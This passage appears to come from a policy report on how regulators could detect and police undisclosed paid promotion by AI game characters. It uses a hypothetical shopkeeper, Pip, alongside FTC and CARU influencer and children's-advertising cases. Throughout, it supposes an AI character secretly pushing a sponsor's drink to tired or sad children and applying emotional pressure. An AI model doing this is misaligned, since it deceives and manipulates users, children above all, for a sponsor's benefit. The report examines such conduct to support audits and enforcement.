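The last row could describe the same promotion as the first. If Pip pushes the drink only to tired players, and they make up a tenth of all players, a rise of 10 percentage points among them raises the overall rate by 1 percentage point. An auditor who knows to test tired players needs 290 conversations in each group, while one who tests all players needs nearly 90 times as many.

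The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. Ten chats from one account aren't independent if Pip remembers the earlier ones, so each conversation needs a fresh account or a reset memory. The auditor should also run the two conditions in random order, in case the model changes during the test. The auditor should choose the brand in advance, because someone who checks 40 brands at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if no brand has paid for promotion.

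Normally only the developer can switch off the sponsor's instruction, so an outsider has no comparison group, only the 87 recommendations in 290 conversations. From these, the outsider can estimate that Pip's true recommendation rate is between about 25% and 35%, but can't tell whether it would have been 20% or 30% without the sponsor.

Substitutes for the missing comparison group all have weaknesses. *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, compared ChatGPT with its own past. The agency tracked 206,412 responses about 43 brands, saw the responses change from 1 December 2025, and concluded that OpenAI was preparing for ads. But its baseline covered only 17 days in November, and an ordinary model update or the Christmas shopping season could have produced the same change.

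A staggered launch allows a better comparison. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, notes that ads reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand only after 26 March 2026, more than six weeks after the United States. If advertising had altered the answers themselves, recommendations of an advertiser's brand might have risen first in the United States and weeks later in Canada. A model update released everywhere at once would not produce that delay. Users on the ad-free plans could be another comparison group, although they may also get different models.

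Tang, Wang and colleagues compared the network's clients with leading brands outside it. Assistants named the clients in 52% of answers and the leaders in 68%. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without the articles, so the figures show an association but don't establish that the articles caused the mentions.

### Inspecting the developer's records

A contract to pay the developer for each mention of the drink is direct proof of the material connection. The system prompt would show how the developer carried out the deal, and logs would show what players heard and whether they got a disclosure. With this evidence, the FTC would not need to prove that payment caused any particular recommendation. Its complaints over paid videos about games similarly described what the sponsors' contracts required.

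The FTC can demand documents from a company it is investigating, but journalists and academics cannot. The FTC still needs a reason to investigate one developer out of thousands, which might come from a complaint, a former employee or a suspicious result in an outside audit.

Pip's current prompt may not show the sponsor's influence. The developer may have removed the sentence about the drink last week, or the influence may lie in the item guide or the game's rules. Investigators therefore need dated copies of everything that shapes Pip's replies.

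With those copies, they could run the missing half of the audit by restoring an old version of Pip, removing the sponsor's material and repeating the conversations. They would also need the same model, which its supplier may have retired. Heineking and colleagues had to replace some of the models behind their original data because the hosting company had discontinued them. If Pip's model is gone, the test would only show how payment affects a similar character, and a developer's lawyers would point that out.

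### Duties that would make proof easier

The least burdensome useful rule would require developers to list each sponsor in a public register, along with what the money buys and when the deal begins and ends. Auditors would then know which brands to test and could start testing before the payments began. A dishonest developer could leave out a sponsor, but a single invoice for the deal would prove the omission. Registration would be easy for the few companies that run the main assistants but harder for a teenager with a popular *Roblox* game, so the platform could provide a standard form.

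An ad archive goes further by keeping the advertising itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to maintain public archives that show each ad, who paid for it and when it ran. A separated ad fits that format, but Pip's promotion has no fixed text, so an archive would have to hold the sponsor's instruction and a sample of the replies it produced. Sponsors would object that rivals could read their sales strategy. Publishing the instruction after the campaign ended would partly address this.

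Pouryousef and colleagues propose that when a tool returns a paid item, it also state that the item is sponsored, who the advertiser is, why the item was selected, what the commercial relationship is and where the link leads. The user's app could show this information regardless of what the model said, and auditors could compare it with the affiliate codes in the links. The proposal works better for a snack order than for a friendly remark, which may not come from a tool.

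Approved researchers could also get a version of Pip that lets them turn the sponsor's instructions on and off, so they could produce both groups of 290 conversations themselves. They should compare this version with the public one, because the developer might supply a better-behaved Pip for testing. If Pip recommends the drink in 30% of test conversations with the instructions on but in 45% of similar conversations in the live game, the two versions differ. Developers would have to pay for building the switch and accept the risk of leaks.

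Logging every conversation would give the fullest evidence of undisclosed selling, but it would also pose the greatest risk to children's privacy. Children may tell Pip their age, their school, what they eat and why they can't sleep. Thieves could exploit a complete archive of these conversations, and advertisers, including the sponsor under investigation, could be tempted to use it. Requiring the developer to keep everything for years would also conflict with US children's privacy rules, which allow online services to keep personal information from children under 13 only for as long as reasonably necessary.

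Most of the proof can be collected without recording what children say. The developer could keep every version of Pip's instructions, item guide and sponsor settings, with dates and the name of the model. These records need not contain personal information, and investigators could test the saved versions with invented players. For live conversations, the log could record only whether a sponsor's instruction was active, whether a disclosure appeared, the player's broad age group and Pip's sentence about the drink, with any personal details removed.

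If a parent complains that Pip used a child's sadness to sell a drink, the smaller log would give the investigator Pip's sentence but not what the child said before it. The developer could let a parent save that conversation and send it to the regulator, while still deleting the others on schedule. This would help only families who noticed something wrong before the deletion date.

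## What the FTC's cases on games, influencers and disguised advertising achieved

The FTC is not known to have charged anyone over paid praise from an AI character. Its closest cases, announced between 2015 and 2017, concern people who praised a games console, a video game, a dress and a gambling site without making their financial interest clear. All four cases settled, so no court tested the evidence, and this section relies on the FTC's allegations.

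### Four hidden sponsorships

Machinima ran a large network of gaming channels on YouTube. In 2013 it agreed with Starcom, Microsoft's advertising agency, to promote the new Xbox One console and three games. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Machinima, Inc*, describes a campaign in two phases. In the first, Machinima recruited five video makers to post two reviews each, gave them talking points and told them to portray Microsoft's products positively. It paid one of them, Tom Cassell, $30,000 and another, Adam Dahlberg, $15,000, and neither mentioned the money.

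In the second phase, Machinima offered its other video makers $1 for every 1,000 views, up to $25,000 for the whole campaign. They could not say anything negative and had to keep the terms confidential. They posted more than 300 videos, which drew over 30 million views in about six weeks, so Machinima paid them less than a tenth of a cent per view.

The FTC charged only Machinima. FTC staff thought Microsoft and Starcom were also responsible, but the agency closed its investigation of them because the disclosure failures appeared to be isolated, and both companies had policies meant to prevent them and quickly made Machinima correct the problem. The order requires Machinima to ensure that its video makers disclose payment, to withhold money from those who don't, and to check again within 90 days of a campaign's start.

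Warner Bros. asked for a disclosure but let video makers put it where few viewers would look. In 2014 its advertising agency paid YouTube personalities, including PewDiePie, to promote the game *Middle-earth: Shadow of Mordor*. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Warner Bros. Home Entertainment Inc*, the videos had to urge viewers to visit the game's website and could not show bugs. Warner Bros. wanted information about the game at the top of the text box under each video, but did not require the disclosure to appear there. Most viewers would have had to click "Show More" to find the disclosure.

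About 30 videos drew more than 5.5 million views. One video maker thanked the company for letting him play for free, when he had also received thousands of dollars. His remark was true, but viewers would have thought a free game was all he got. Pip's developer could mislead players the same way by disclosing that the drink company supplied artwork for the game but leaving out its monthly payment.

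Lord & Taylor, a department store chain, used the same approach to sell a dress. In March 2015, it gave the dress to 50 fashion influencers and paid each $1,000 to $4,000 to post a photograph of themselves wearing it. The contracts specified the hashtag and the store's account name but did not require a disclosure. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Lord & Taylor, LLC*, company representatives approved all 50 posts in advance and edited some of the wording but did not add disclosures. The posts reached 11.4 million Instagram users, and the dress sold out.

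The store also paid for an article and an Instagram post by *Nylon*, a fashion magazine, and approved both with no disclosure of the payment. The FTC called the case its first of this kind since its December 2015 statement on disguised advertising. It charged Lord & Taylor but not the magazine or the influencers.

In the fourth case, Cassell and Trevor Martin promoted a gambling website they owned. They posted videos of themselves gambling on the site, CSGO Lotto, where players bet virtual items from the game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* that could also be sold for real money. In one video, Martin promised to show viewers how to win $13,000 in five minutes. He was the company's president and Cassell its vice president, but according to the FTC, they presented themselves as ordinary users. They also paid other influencers $2,500 to $55,000 to promote the site and barred them from criticising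 it.

This was the FTC's first case against individual influencers. The final order, which the FTC (2017) approved that November, covers both men and their company.

| Case | What people were not clearly told | Main evidence | Charged | Money paid to the FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinima | Reviewers received payment | Contracts, talking points, approved videos | The network | None |
| Warner Bros. | Reviewers received payment | Contract terms, position of the disclosures | The game's publisher | None |
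| Lord & Taylor | Influencers and a magazine received payment | Contracts, edited posts, an approved article | The store | None |
| CSGO Lotto | Two promoters owned the site and others received payment | Ownership, payments, public videos | The company and both owners | None |

The FTC's order against Warner Bros., *In the Matter of Warner Bros. Home Entertainment Inc.*, is a useful model for what the commission might demand of Pip's sponsor. Warner Bros. must get a signed statement from each influencer agreeing to disclose their connection to the company, review what they post, and stop paying anyone who hides it. It can give one warning if the failure was accidental. It must also monitor any agency it hires. The order lasts at least 20 years.

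Pip can't sign anything, so a similar order would have to place that duty on the developer. The Warner Bros. order defines an influencer as "an individual or organization", and a company could argue that an AI character is neither. The FTC could answer that the developer is an organization and provides the endorsement through Pip. A new order could avoid the argument by explicitly covering AI characters.

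### What made the cases winnable

In most of these cases the companies had put their influence over the content in writing. Machinima supplied talking points, Warner Bros. required positive sentiment, and Lord & Taylor read the captions before they appeared. They would have struggled to claim that the speakers were free to say what they liked. Because the posts were public, investigators could also save a video or caption and show that the disclosure was missing or hard to find.

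The FTC usually charged a company with falsely presenting paid promoters as independent and, as a separate count, with failing to disclose a connection that would matter to buyers. The second charge is easier to apply to Pip because it doesn't depend on how much control the drink company has over Pip's opinion.

Pip's sponsorship contract and system prompt would be equally good evidence, but investigators would lack several things that helped in the earlier cases:

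- **A fixed message.** Everyone who opened PewDiePie's video saw the same recording, unlike Pip's players.
- **Advance approval.** Lord & Taylor's staff saw each caption without a disclosure. The drink company might never read Pip's replies, and could say that it did not know the developer had left the disclosure out.
- **A visible audience.** YouTube counts views in public, but only the developer may know how many players heard about the drink.

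A sponsor that deliberately avoids reading Pip's replies could still be liable, but it might leave fewer damaging emails than one that checks the replies. To avoid giving sponsors a reason not to check, the FTC should give credit for monitoring, as it did for Microsoft and Starcom.

Another weakness is harder to fix with records. The FTC alleged that viewers took the reviewers for impartial enthusiasts and the influencers for people knowledgeable about fashion. People need not think that Pip, a cartoon shopkeeper, is an expert on soft drinks, so the FTC would have to rely more on Pip's apparent wish to help, or on a specific claim about the drink.

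### What Genshin Impact shows about selling to minors

Paimon, the childlike fairy who guides players through the fantasy game *Genshin Impact*, is much closer to Pip, but the FTC did not allege that the game used her for disguised advertising. The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Cognosphere, LLC* (2025), notes that players open loot boxes through a menu associated with her. A loot box is a mystery prize whose contents players discover only after paying. A shop called "Paimon's Bargains" lets players exchange one virtual currency for the tokens they need to open loot boxes.

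The Justice Department filed the complaint for the FTC on 17 January 2025 against the game's publishers. The first of its five counts concerned children's personal data. The second and third alleged that the publishers had misled players about the odds and cost of prizes. *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) summarises the remaining charges as unfair marketing of virtual currency and loot boxes to children and teenagers.

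The odds show why price matters more than a label in such a case. The complaint puts the chance of winning a featured hero at 0.3% per box. Ignoring the game's guarantees, a player who opens 50 boxes has this chance of winning at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.14

That is 14%, and each box costs about $2 to $3. The prize is eventually guaranteed, but a player might need 180 boxes, which would cost $360 to $540. Players must also convert real money into one virtual currency, then another, then tokens. A child would learn almost nothing about any of this from a notice that "the developer earns money when you buy from Paimon."

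The complaint also covers paid influencers. The companies paid Alia Shelesh, known as SSSniperWolf, more than $100,000 for two short videos and asked her to convey that opening boxes was exciting. One video, which drew over ten million views, showed her winning the featured hero in a way the actual game would not allow. For instance, she opened twelve boxes in a row, although the game permits no more than ten. The FTC objected that the win was fake and made the prize look easier to get. No count concerns a failure to disclose that she was paid.

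The Justice Department also did not allege in any count that a friendly character may not sell to children. It mentions Paimon's childlike appearance mainly as evidence that the game was aimed at children, which brought the game under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). A cheerful cartoon shopkeeper could likewise be evidence that Pip's game is aimed at children.

The companies agreed to pay $20 million, block purchases by players under 16 without a parent's consent, and disclose the odds and the exchange rates between currencies, according to ICPEN's *FTC takes action against Genshin Impact Game Developer*. The payment was about 0.5% of the more than $4 billion that the game had earned worldwide. The purchase block may do more for children, because it works even if a child trusts Paimon and doesn't understand the shop.

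The case is a weaker precedent for in-game selling than the settlement suggests. All five commissioners voted to refer it to the Justice Department, but Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented on the last three counts, according to the FTC announcement reposted by Graphic Policy. Those counts covered the cost of prizes and the unfair selling practices. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman later that month. A future case based only on how a character sells to teenagers could therefore meet resistance inside the agency, while one about children's data or false odds has broader support.

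### The doll that liked Disney films

The problem of promotion by a conversational character arose with a doll called My Friend Cayla, almost a decade before AI characters reached *Fortnite*. The doll connected to a phone app, recognised children's speech and answered them. In December 2016 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other consumer groups complained to the FTC about its maker, Genesis Toys, and Nuance, which supplied its speech technology.

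Most of the complaint concerned recordings of children and weak security, but the groups also objected to Cayla's dozens of pre-programmed phrases about Disney films and theme parks. The doll told children that her favourite film was *The Little Mermaid* and that she loved going to Disneyland. The groups called this undisclosed product placement and argued that young children would have trouble recognising it as advertising.

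The FTC never announced a case against either company over the doll. In 2017 it updated its advice on children's privacy to mention connected toys, which addressed the recordings but not the praise for Disney. That same year, Germany's telecommunications regulator banned Cayla as a concealed listening device. No public finding established whether Disney had paid for the lines, and unpaid praise would not have needed a label.

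Cayla would have been easier to investigate than Pip because her Disney lines were scripted. Anyone with the doll or its software could list them and compare them with any contract. The FTC brought no public case over the lines, so toy makers got no ruling on when a character naming its favourite film counts as advertising. The lack of a case doesn't show that the FTC considered the lines lawful, since it often closes inquiries without explanation.

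### Why the first violation is often free

None of the four companies in the influencer cases paid the FTC anything, although the campaigns reached millions of people. Manatt's *FTC Settles Social Media Influencer Investigation With CSGO Lotto* and Next TV's *Warner Bros. Settles FTC Game Promotion Complaint* both note that there were no fines. Section 5 generally doesn't let the FTC fine a company for a first deceptive act. Instead, the agency usually negotiates a consent order, in which the company promises to follow specified rules. A company that breaks the order can face a civil penalty for each violation. The maximum was $16,000 when the FTC settled with Lord & Taylor and $53,088 by 2025.

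The FTC used to be able to obtain money another way, by asking a federal court to make a company give up its gains or repay customers, without first holding its own administrative hearing. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency had relied on, lets courts order a company to stop a practice but not to pay money. The FTC can still seek repayment after an administrative case, but it must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This route takes longer, and a developer who had put a vague disclosure in Pip's character description could argue that the conduct did not meet that standard.

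Some first violations carry penalties. COPPA allows this, so the FTC could seek penalties in its *Genshin Impact* complaint. The FTC can also send a company a notice of penalty offences, which lists practices it has already found unlawful in contested cases. If the company later knowingly engages in one of them, the FTC can seek penalties. In October 2021 it sent notices about endorsements to more than 700 companies, and the listed practices included failing to disclose an unexpected material connection. A large drink company is more likely to have received one than Pip's developer. Even with a notice, the FTC would have to persuade a court that the older cases cover a generated character.

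A rule on fake reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, also allows penalties for knowing violations. It covers testimonials from customers who don't exist, including AI-generated ones. It might apply to a realistic AI companion that claims to be a satisfied customer of a headache remedy, but it is a poor fit for Pip, a character players know is invented.

States can sometimes get money when the FTC can't. In 2022 the FTC and seven states settled with Google and the radio company iHeartMedia over advertisements in which presenters praised a Pixel phone they had not used. The companies paid the states $9.4 million. The case concerned false claims of personal experience, not hidden sponsorship, but the presenters read praise that a sponsor had supplied, much as Pip would.

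An example with invented figures illustrates the developer's incentives. Suppose the drink company pays the developer $200,000, there is a 5% chance that the FTC brings a case, and settling it would cost $300,000 in legal fees and monitoring. The expected cost is 0.05 × $300,000 = $15,000, far less than the payment, so a developer interested only in money would take the deal. At that 5% chance, a case would have to cost more than $4 million to change the decision. If better records raised the chance to 50%, a cost above $400,000 would be enough.

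If the developer let Pip make 1,000 undisclosed recommendations after a consent order, and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $53 million. A court would probably set a much lower figure, but the developer would still have a real reason to obey. However, thousands of small developers could each run one profitable campaign before the FTC had an order against any of them.

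### Recent cases and the companion chatbot inquiry

The FTC was still pursuing hidden endorsements in January 2025, when it announced a settlement with accessiBe, which sold software that it said used AI to make websites accessible to disabled people. The FTC alleged that the product did not work as advertised and that the company had made articles and reviews look independent while hiding its ties to their authors. AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million. A company can agree to pay in a settlement even when the FTC would struggle to get the same sum from a court, but the alleged false claims about the product gave the agency more to bargain with than hidden sponsorship alone would have.

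An earlier case is closer to that of an assistant that ranks products for sponsors. In 2020 LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, paid $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had called its rankings objective while selling higher positions to companies.

No known public FTC case from 2025 or 2026 concerns an undisclosed sponsor behind an AI agent's words. But in September 2025 the agency asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, which make companion chatbots, how they earn money. It did so through orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information from companies for a study without accusing them of breaking the law.

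In the orders, the FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, design and approve characters, and use what people say in conversations. It also asked about their testing for harm to children and teenagers, and about what they tell users and parents. Full answers could show whether a company rewards characters for keeping people talking, sells access to those conversations or lets businesses influence the characters. But the inquiry was mainly about safety, and the seven companies that received orders do not include the many independent developers who could put a sponsored shopkeeper in a game.

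The FTC is not known to have published findings from the orders or to have brought a case based on them. So far, the public knows what the agency asked the companies but little about how they answered. A study can take years, and the confidential answers may still help the agency decide what to investigate.

### Whether disclosure improved

Cassell's record is the clearest sign that public embarrassment was not enough, although he is only one person and had more warning than most. The FTC's complaint against Machinima, announced in September 2015, described the $30,000 he had received. CSGO Lotto began operating and advertising late that year. Tubefilter (2017) pointed out the connection when the CSGO Lotto case settled. The FTC had not charged him in the Machinima case, so he might have concluded that disclosure was the network's responsibility.

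Warner Bros. also drew a complaint after signing its order. In *Warner Bros. Home Entertainment Inc.’s Violation of 2016 FTC Order* (2017), the watchdog group Truth in Advertising reported that PewDiePie's video still had its disclosure behind the "Show More" button almost a year later. The video had gained over 170,000 views since the FTC acted. The group called the hidden disclosure a violation, but the order did not expressly require Warner Bros. to correct old videos, and the FTC is not known to have sought a penalty. An order about Pip should specify what happens to recommendations already in players' saved conversations and in Pip's memory.

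In April 2017 the FTC also sent more than 90 letters to influencers and brands, explaining when they had to disclose a connection. By September it had sent firmer warnings to 21 of the influencers. Letters are a cheap way to reach people who don't know the rules, but they have less effect on people who know the rules and expect no penalty.

Larger studies found much undisclosed promotion after the cases. Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty reported in *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018) that only about one in ten YouTube videos and Pinterest posts with affiliate links contained any disclosure. Ershov, He and Seiler studied more than 100 million posts for *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed? Evidence from Twitter*. They estimated that 96% of sponsored posts did not disclose the sponsorship, and that this share fell only slightly over time despite stronger enforcement. They had to infer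 which posts were sponsored, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

These studies can't show what would have happened without the FTC's cases. Disclosure might have been even rarer. Some large companies probably improved their contracts and monitoring, and the agency's treatment of Microsoft gave them a reason to.

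## How CARU's rules for advertising to children have been enforced

The closest thing to a written rule for Pip comes from the advertising industry rather than the FTC. Since 2023, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), which deals with advertising to children under 13, has told companies that non-player characters used as advertisements need a disclosure. CARU can't fine anyone, so the rule works only if companies agree to follow it or a government agency acts when they don't.

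### How a case runs

CARU dates from 1974 and belongs to BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs several self-regulatory bodies. BBB National Programs' web page *Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU)* lists 28 corporate supporters, including Disney, Google, Mattel, McDonald's, Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. CARU also sells services such as privacy certification and pre-launch product reviews. A soft drink company that pays for Pip's praise could therefore also be supporting the body that judges its advertising.

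A case can start when CARU's staff spot a problem in an app or video for children, or when a consumer or competitor complains. CARU writes to the company, discusses changes with it and publishes a decision, often with a statement from the company about whether it will comply. ASRC, which set the procedures at the time, described this to the FTC in 2013 as voluntary self-regulation. A separate review board hears appeals. Summaries of decisions are public, but the full text requires a subscription.

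Suppose a CARU employee plays Pip's game while posing as a nine-year-old, mentions being tired, and hears about the cold drink under the counter. CARU could ask the developer whether the drink company pays for that line, but it couldn't force the developer to hand over the contract. If the developer didn't respond, CARU could refer the case to the FTC or a state attorney general, who have the legal authority to demand documents.

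CARU also runs a safe harbor programme under COPPA, the federal law on children's online privacy. COPPA lets the FTC approve these industry programmes, which check how companies handle children's data, and CARU's is the oldest. A company that joins and follows the programme's rules can display CARU's seal and gets some protection from FTC action over children's privacy, but not over advertising.

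### The rules that apply to Pip

CARU's latest known Advertising Guidelines took effect in 2022. BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit Issues Revised Guidelines for Responsible Advertising to Children* explains that the revision raised the main age limit from under 12 to under 13 and covered child-directed content on every platform. CARU planned to add interpretations through published questions and answers.

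The most important provision for Pip is that "Advertisements must be easily identifiable as Advertising". Truth in Advertising's *Walmart Universe of Play* (2023) quotes this and a related rule that advertising should not blur the distinction between advertising and other content. The rule expressly covers ads built into a game or activity. When Pip recommends the drink in the same voice it uses to talk about lanterns, a child has no way to identify the ad.

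Any disclosure must be one that children are likely to notice, and its wording must account for their limited vocabulary. "Sponsored" would be risky for Pip, since some children misunderstand the word.

The Guidelines also prohibit manipulative tactics, including "social pressure or validation", that get children to view ads or engage with them unknowingly. Pip would probably break this rule if it told a child that it had put a can on ice for the two of them and would be sad to drink alone. Labeling the remark as an ad would not make it acceptable, because the rule prohibits the pressure regardless of who paid.

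When someone endorses a product, CARU holds both the advertiser and the endorser responsible for the claims and expects them to disclose their relationship. These requirements are milder than the host-selling rules for television, which bar a programme's characters from the commercials around it.

The Guidelines make an exception for advertising that is "so clearly commercial in nature" that children will probably recognise it without a label. Television commercials qualify, as do many of an advertiser's own websites and apps. Pip's remark clearly does not qualify, but the exception has caused problems in another game.

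CARU looks at the product itself to decide whether a game open to all ages counts as directed to children. It decided that a SpongeBob cooking game was partly for children because of its subject, animated characters, music and simple play, even though the company said nostalgic adults also used it. CARU could treat a game with a cartoon shopkeeper the same way.

### CARU's guidance on avatars and AI characters

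CARU first addressed virtual characters in a warning about the metaverse, a loose term for shared virtual worlds such as *Roblox*. The warning, BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit Issues Compliance Warning for Child-Directed Advertising* (2022), mentions "avatar influencers that can interact directly with children to promote brands". CARU was concerned that children might not know whether such an avatar was advertising or just expressing a personal preference. It promised to look for clear disclosures of the relationship between influencer and advertiser, and to enforce its Guidelines strictly.

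Kelley Drye's *CARU and FTC Express Concerns about Advertising to Kids in the Metaverse* (2022) also quotes CARU on why characters are a special problem. Children interact with them directly, "potentially creating a sense of personal connection to and trust in the messages". CARU wrote this in August 2022, before most people had talked to an AI chatbot, but the description fits Pip's regular customers well.

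The Metaverse Guardrails followed in October 2023, after CARU consulted a working group. According to Advertising Law Updates' *CARU Releases "Metaverse Guardrails" Outlining Best Practices for Advertising to Children*, CARU wants a disclosure when a non-player character that a company owns or operates is meant as an advertisement in someone else's game. The disclosure has to come when the player first interacts with the character.

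If the drink company put its own character behind a door at the back of Pip's shop, that wording would require a disclosure as soon as a child spoke to the character. It doesn't literally cover Pip, because the game's developer owns both Pip and the game. The developer would instead fall under a more general item in the Guardrails, which calls for a disclosure whenever an endorser has a material connection to the seller.

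Disclosure is also hard to time when players already know the character. A child might have visited Pip every week for six months before the drink company started paying. A notice at the first meeting would have come before the sponsorship began, and a notice given only to new players would miss the children who trust Pip most. The Guardrails mention persistent and spoken disclosures among the things that make a notice clear to a child, and Pip would need both. But CARU presents the whole document as best practice, which leaves the developer a lot of discretion.

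In May 2024 CARU issued a warning about AI, and BBB National Programs (2024) confirmed that the Guidelines apply whether or not a company uses AI to create or deliver an ad. Pip's developer therefore can't escape them by pointing out that no person wrote the line about the drink. On characters, however, CARU specifically warned that avatars and simulated influencers could "mislead children into believing they are engaging with a real person".

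BBB National Programs' *Generative AI & Kids* (2025), a guide that CARU calls a risk matrix, is the most detailed of these documents. It covers companies that use virtual influencers, digital avatars or chatbots with children. CARU advises them to review AI output thoroughly, have evidence for any claim a chatbot makes, and tell children that they are talking to an AI tool, not a person.

Another page of the guide lists "hidden marketing" among the risks of AI influencers and targeted ads in games. It recommends "transparent and clear disclosures of advertising" but doesn't explain how to fit one into a conversation. CARU also recommends against designing chatbots to mimic human interaction. Following that advice literally would rule out most of what makes Pip fun to talk to, but it would protect children more than any label.

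The guide isn't binding. It took 15 months to write, with help from toy, gaming, food and streaming companies. In both AI documents, CARU is concerned with deception about who is human. But a notice that a character isn't human, like those the state chatbot laws require, would not reveal the drink company's sponsorship. The 2022 warning addresses sponsorship more directly, although it was written for an older technology.

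Some of the risks CARU has discussed since are still hypothetical. MediaPost's *CARU Issues Guidance For AI Aimed At Kids* describes one in which a company knows a child has red hair and freckles and creates a virtual influencer to match. BBB National Programs has since moved its AI work into a sister body that also covers teenagers. That body runs the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative*, which in 2026 was inviting companies to commit to protecting young people who use chatbots. It is not known to have published a rule on paid recommendations.

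### The SpongeBob game

*SpongeBob: Krusty Cook-Off* is a mobile cooking game for ages four and up. CARU found the game through routine monitoring and decided in September 2022 that its owner, Tilting Point Media, had broken CARU's advertising and privacy rules.

BBB National Programs' *CARU Finds Tilting Point Media in Violation of COPPA* (2022) describes ads that appeared when a child finished a level. Players could not dismiss them without watching to the end or downloading another app. Many of the ads were playable and resembled the game, so it was hard to tell the two apart. The game also offered coins and gems for watching ads, and it used tiny text to disclose that a button led to an ad.

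Tilting Point cooperated with CARU. It split the game into a version for children under 13 and another for everyone else, and agreed to make its ad labels clearer and its exit buttons easier to find. CARU also told it to drop an ad network that had served unsafe ads. These were detailed product changes compared with the FTC's influencer cases, and the company made some of them before the decision came out.

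The case also raised privacy issues, because CARU had been able to use the app as a 10-year-old and consent to personalised advertising. In June 2024 Tilting Point agreed to pay $500,000 in civil penalties to settle with California's attorney general and the Los Angeles city attorney. According to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *Attorney General Bonta, L.A. City Attorney Feldstein Soto, Announce $500,000 Settlement* (2024), the two offices' joint investigation found that the game's age screen did not encourage children to give their real age, and that badly configured software had led to the collection and sale of children's data without parental consent.

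The officials noted that CARU had investigated first and that the company had taken "some corrective action". They did not say that CARU had referred the case to them, and CARU would not normally refer a company that had cooperated fully. CARU's published decision may still have pointed investigators to the game.

Tilting Point paid the half-million dollars for violating privacy law and paid nothing for running ads that looked like the game. The settlement also requires the company to follow laws and best practices on advertising to minors and to report on its compliance every year. Pip's developer would face a much greater legal risk for keeping a record of a child's age and bedtime than for failing to disclose who paid to promote the drink.

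### Walmart's toy game on Roblox

Walmart launched Universe of Play on *Roblox* in September 2022. Children could ride scooters, hunt for dinosaur eggs and make a wish list of toys that Walmart sold. In December it joined CARU's safe harbor programme, and CARU announced that the game would comply with both its Guidelines and COPPA.

Truth in Advertising and three other groups complained to CARU on 23 January 2023. They had entered the game with an account for a child born in 2018. Large wrapped presents stood around the virtual world, and a player who opened one found a picture of a toy. The words "This is an advertisement" appeared at the bottom in small black print. Children therefore saw the disclosure only after opening the present, and several of the toys were for children as young as three, many of whom can't read.

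CARU answered eight days later and refused to act. In BBB National Programs' *Response to January 23 Letter Regarding Walmart's Universe of Play Roblox Experience* (2023), it relied on the exception for obviously commercial content. Walmart's logo and branding appeared throughout the game, which was modelled on the company's toy catalogue. CARU thought this gave children "the visual cues they need to understand the experience is advertising".

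This is hard to reconcile with CARU's metaverse warning from five months earlier, which called it "imperative" to disclose conspicuously, in language children understand, that sponsored worlds are advertising. The research on advergames also gives little reason to think that a young child who sees a shop's logo will conclude that the game is an ad. And as Truth in Advertising pointed out in March, many *Roblox* games use Walmart's branding without being ads, so children can't reliably identify an ad by its logo.

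*Roblox* itself adopted a stricter standard that same month. Its new advertising rules required developers to label ads in simple language and included the line "Reference to the name of an advertiser alone is insufficient". If CARU's reasoning applied to Pip, the developer could argue that saying the drink's name is enough disclosure. That argument is weaker under the Guardrails that CARU published later in 2023, which list advergames among the things that need a disclosure.

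CARU was also badly placed to judge the complaint. Walmart had paid to join the programme, and CARU had already certified the game, so a finding against Walmart would have been a finding against CARU's own review. This doesn't prove that money influenced the decision, but parents had no way to tell whether it did. An independent reviewer could have reached the same result, and CARU acknowledged in its letter that views differ in such cases.

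The complainants also objected that CARU had extended a privacy programme into a safe harbor for advertising. GlobeNewswire's *Walmart Removes Child Advergame from Roblox After Advocates Send Warning* (2023) reports that they feared companies would seem to be shielded from the FTC when they were not. CARU edited its description of the programme in April 2023. Walmart seems to have valued CARU's approval. MarTech's *Walmart pulls Universe of Play off Roblox platform after consumer groups' complaint* reports the company's statement that CARU had cleared the game before launch, but CARU's letter dates the certification to December, about three months after the launch.

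Walmart removed the game in March 2023 and said it had always planned to. CARU said the removal did not result from any review. The complaint may have led Walmart to remove it sooner, but nobody outside the company can know whether it did.

### The decision against Roblox

In April 2022, Truth in Advertising complained to the FTC about *Roblox* as a whole, accusing the company of failing to make advertisers disclose promotions in content for children. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advertising Watchdog Urges FTC to Investigate Roblox* (2022), the complaint also covered brands' use of avatar influencers, some of them controlled by AI. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over the complaint.

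In May 2023, CARU found that Roblox had not made sure children knew when games and videos on its platform contained advertising, and that influencers paid by Roblox had not disclosed the payment in a way children could understand. Roblox had disputed its responsibility for ads that brands and developers created between themselves. GALA's *Roblox Found in Violation of CARU's Advertising Guidelines* reports that CARU accepted that Roblox was not the advertiser in those cases but thought it had an important role in helping others comply. A platform that hosts Pip could expect CARU to take the same view, which goes further than the FTC's usual position on platforms.

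Roblox agreed to follow the recommendations on influencers but disputed some of the others, which CARU could not force it to accept. Roblox said it was "disappointed with the CARU decision" in a statement quoted by PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox ads come under fire from the Children's Advertising Review Unit*.

Roblox announced the larger change in March 2023, while CARU was still investigating. Developers would have to block advertising from children under 13, starting on 15 June. Truth in Advertising thought that many of the new rules responded to its FTC complaint, but the timing is just as consistent with a response to CARU's inquiry. Roblox may have been reacting to both, or protecting a growing advertising business from worse trouble later.

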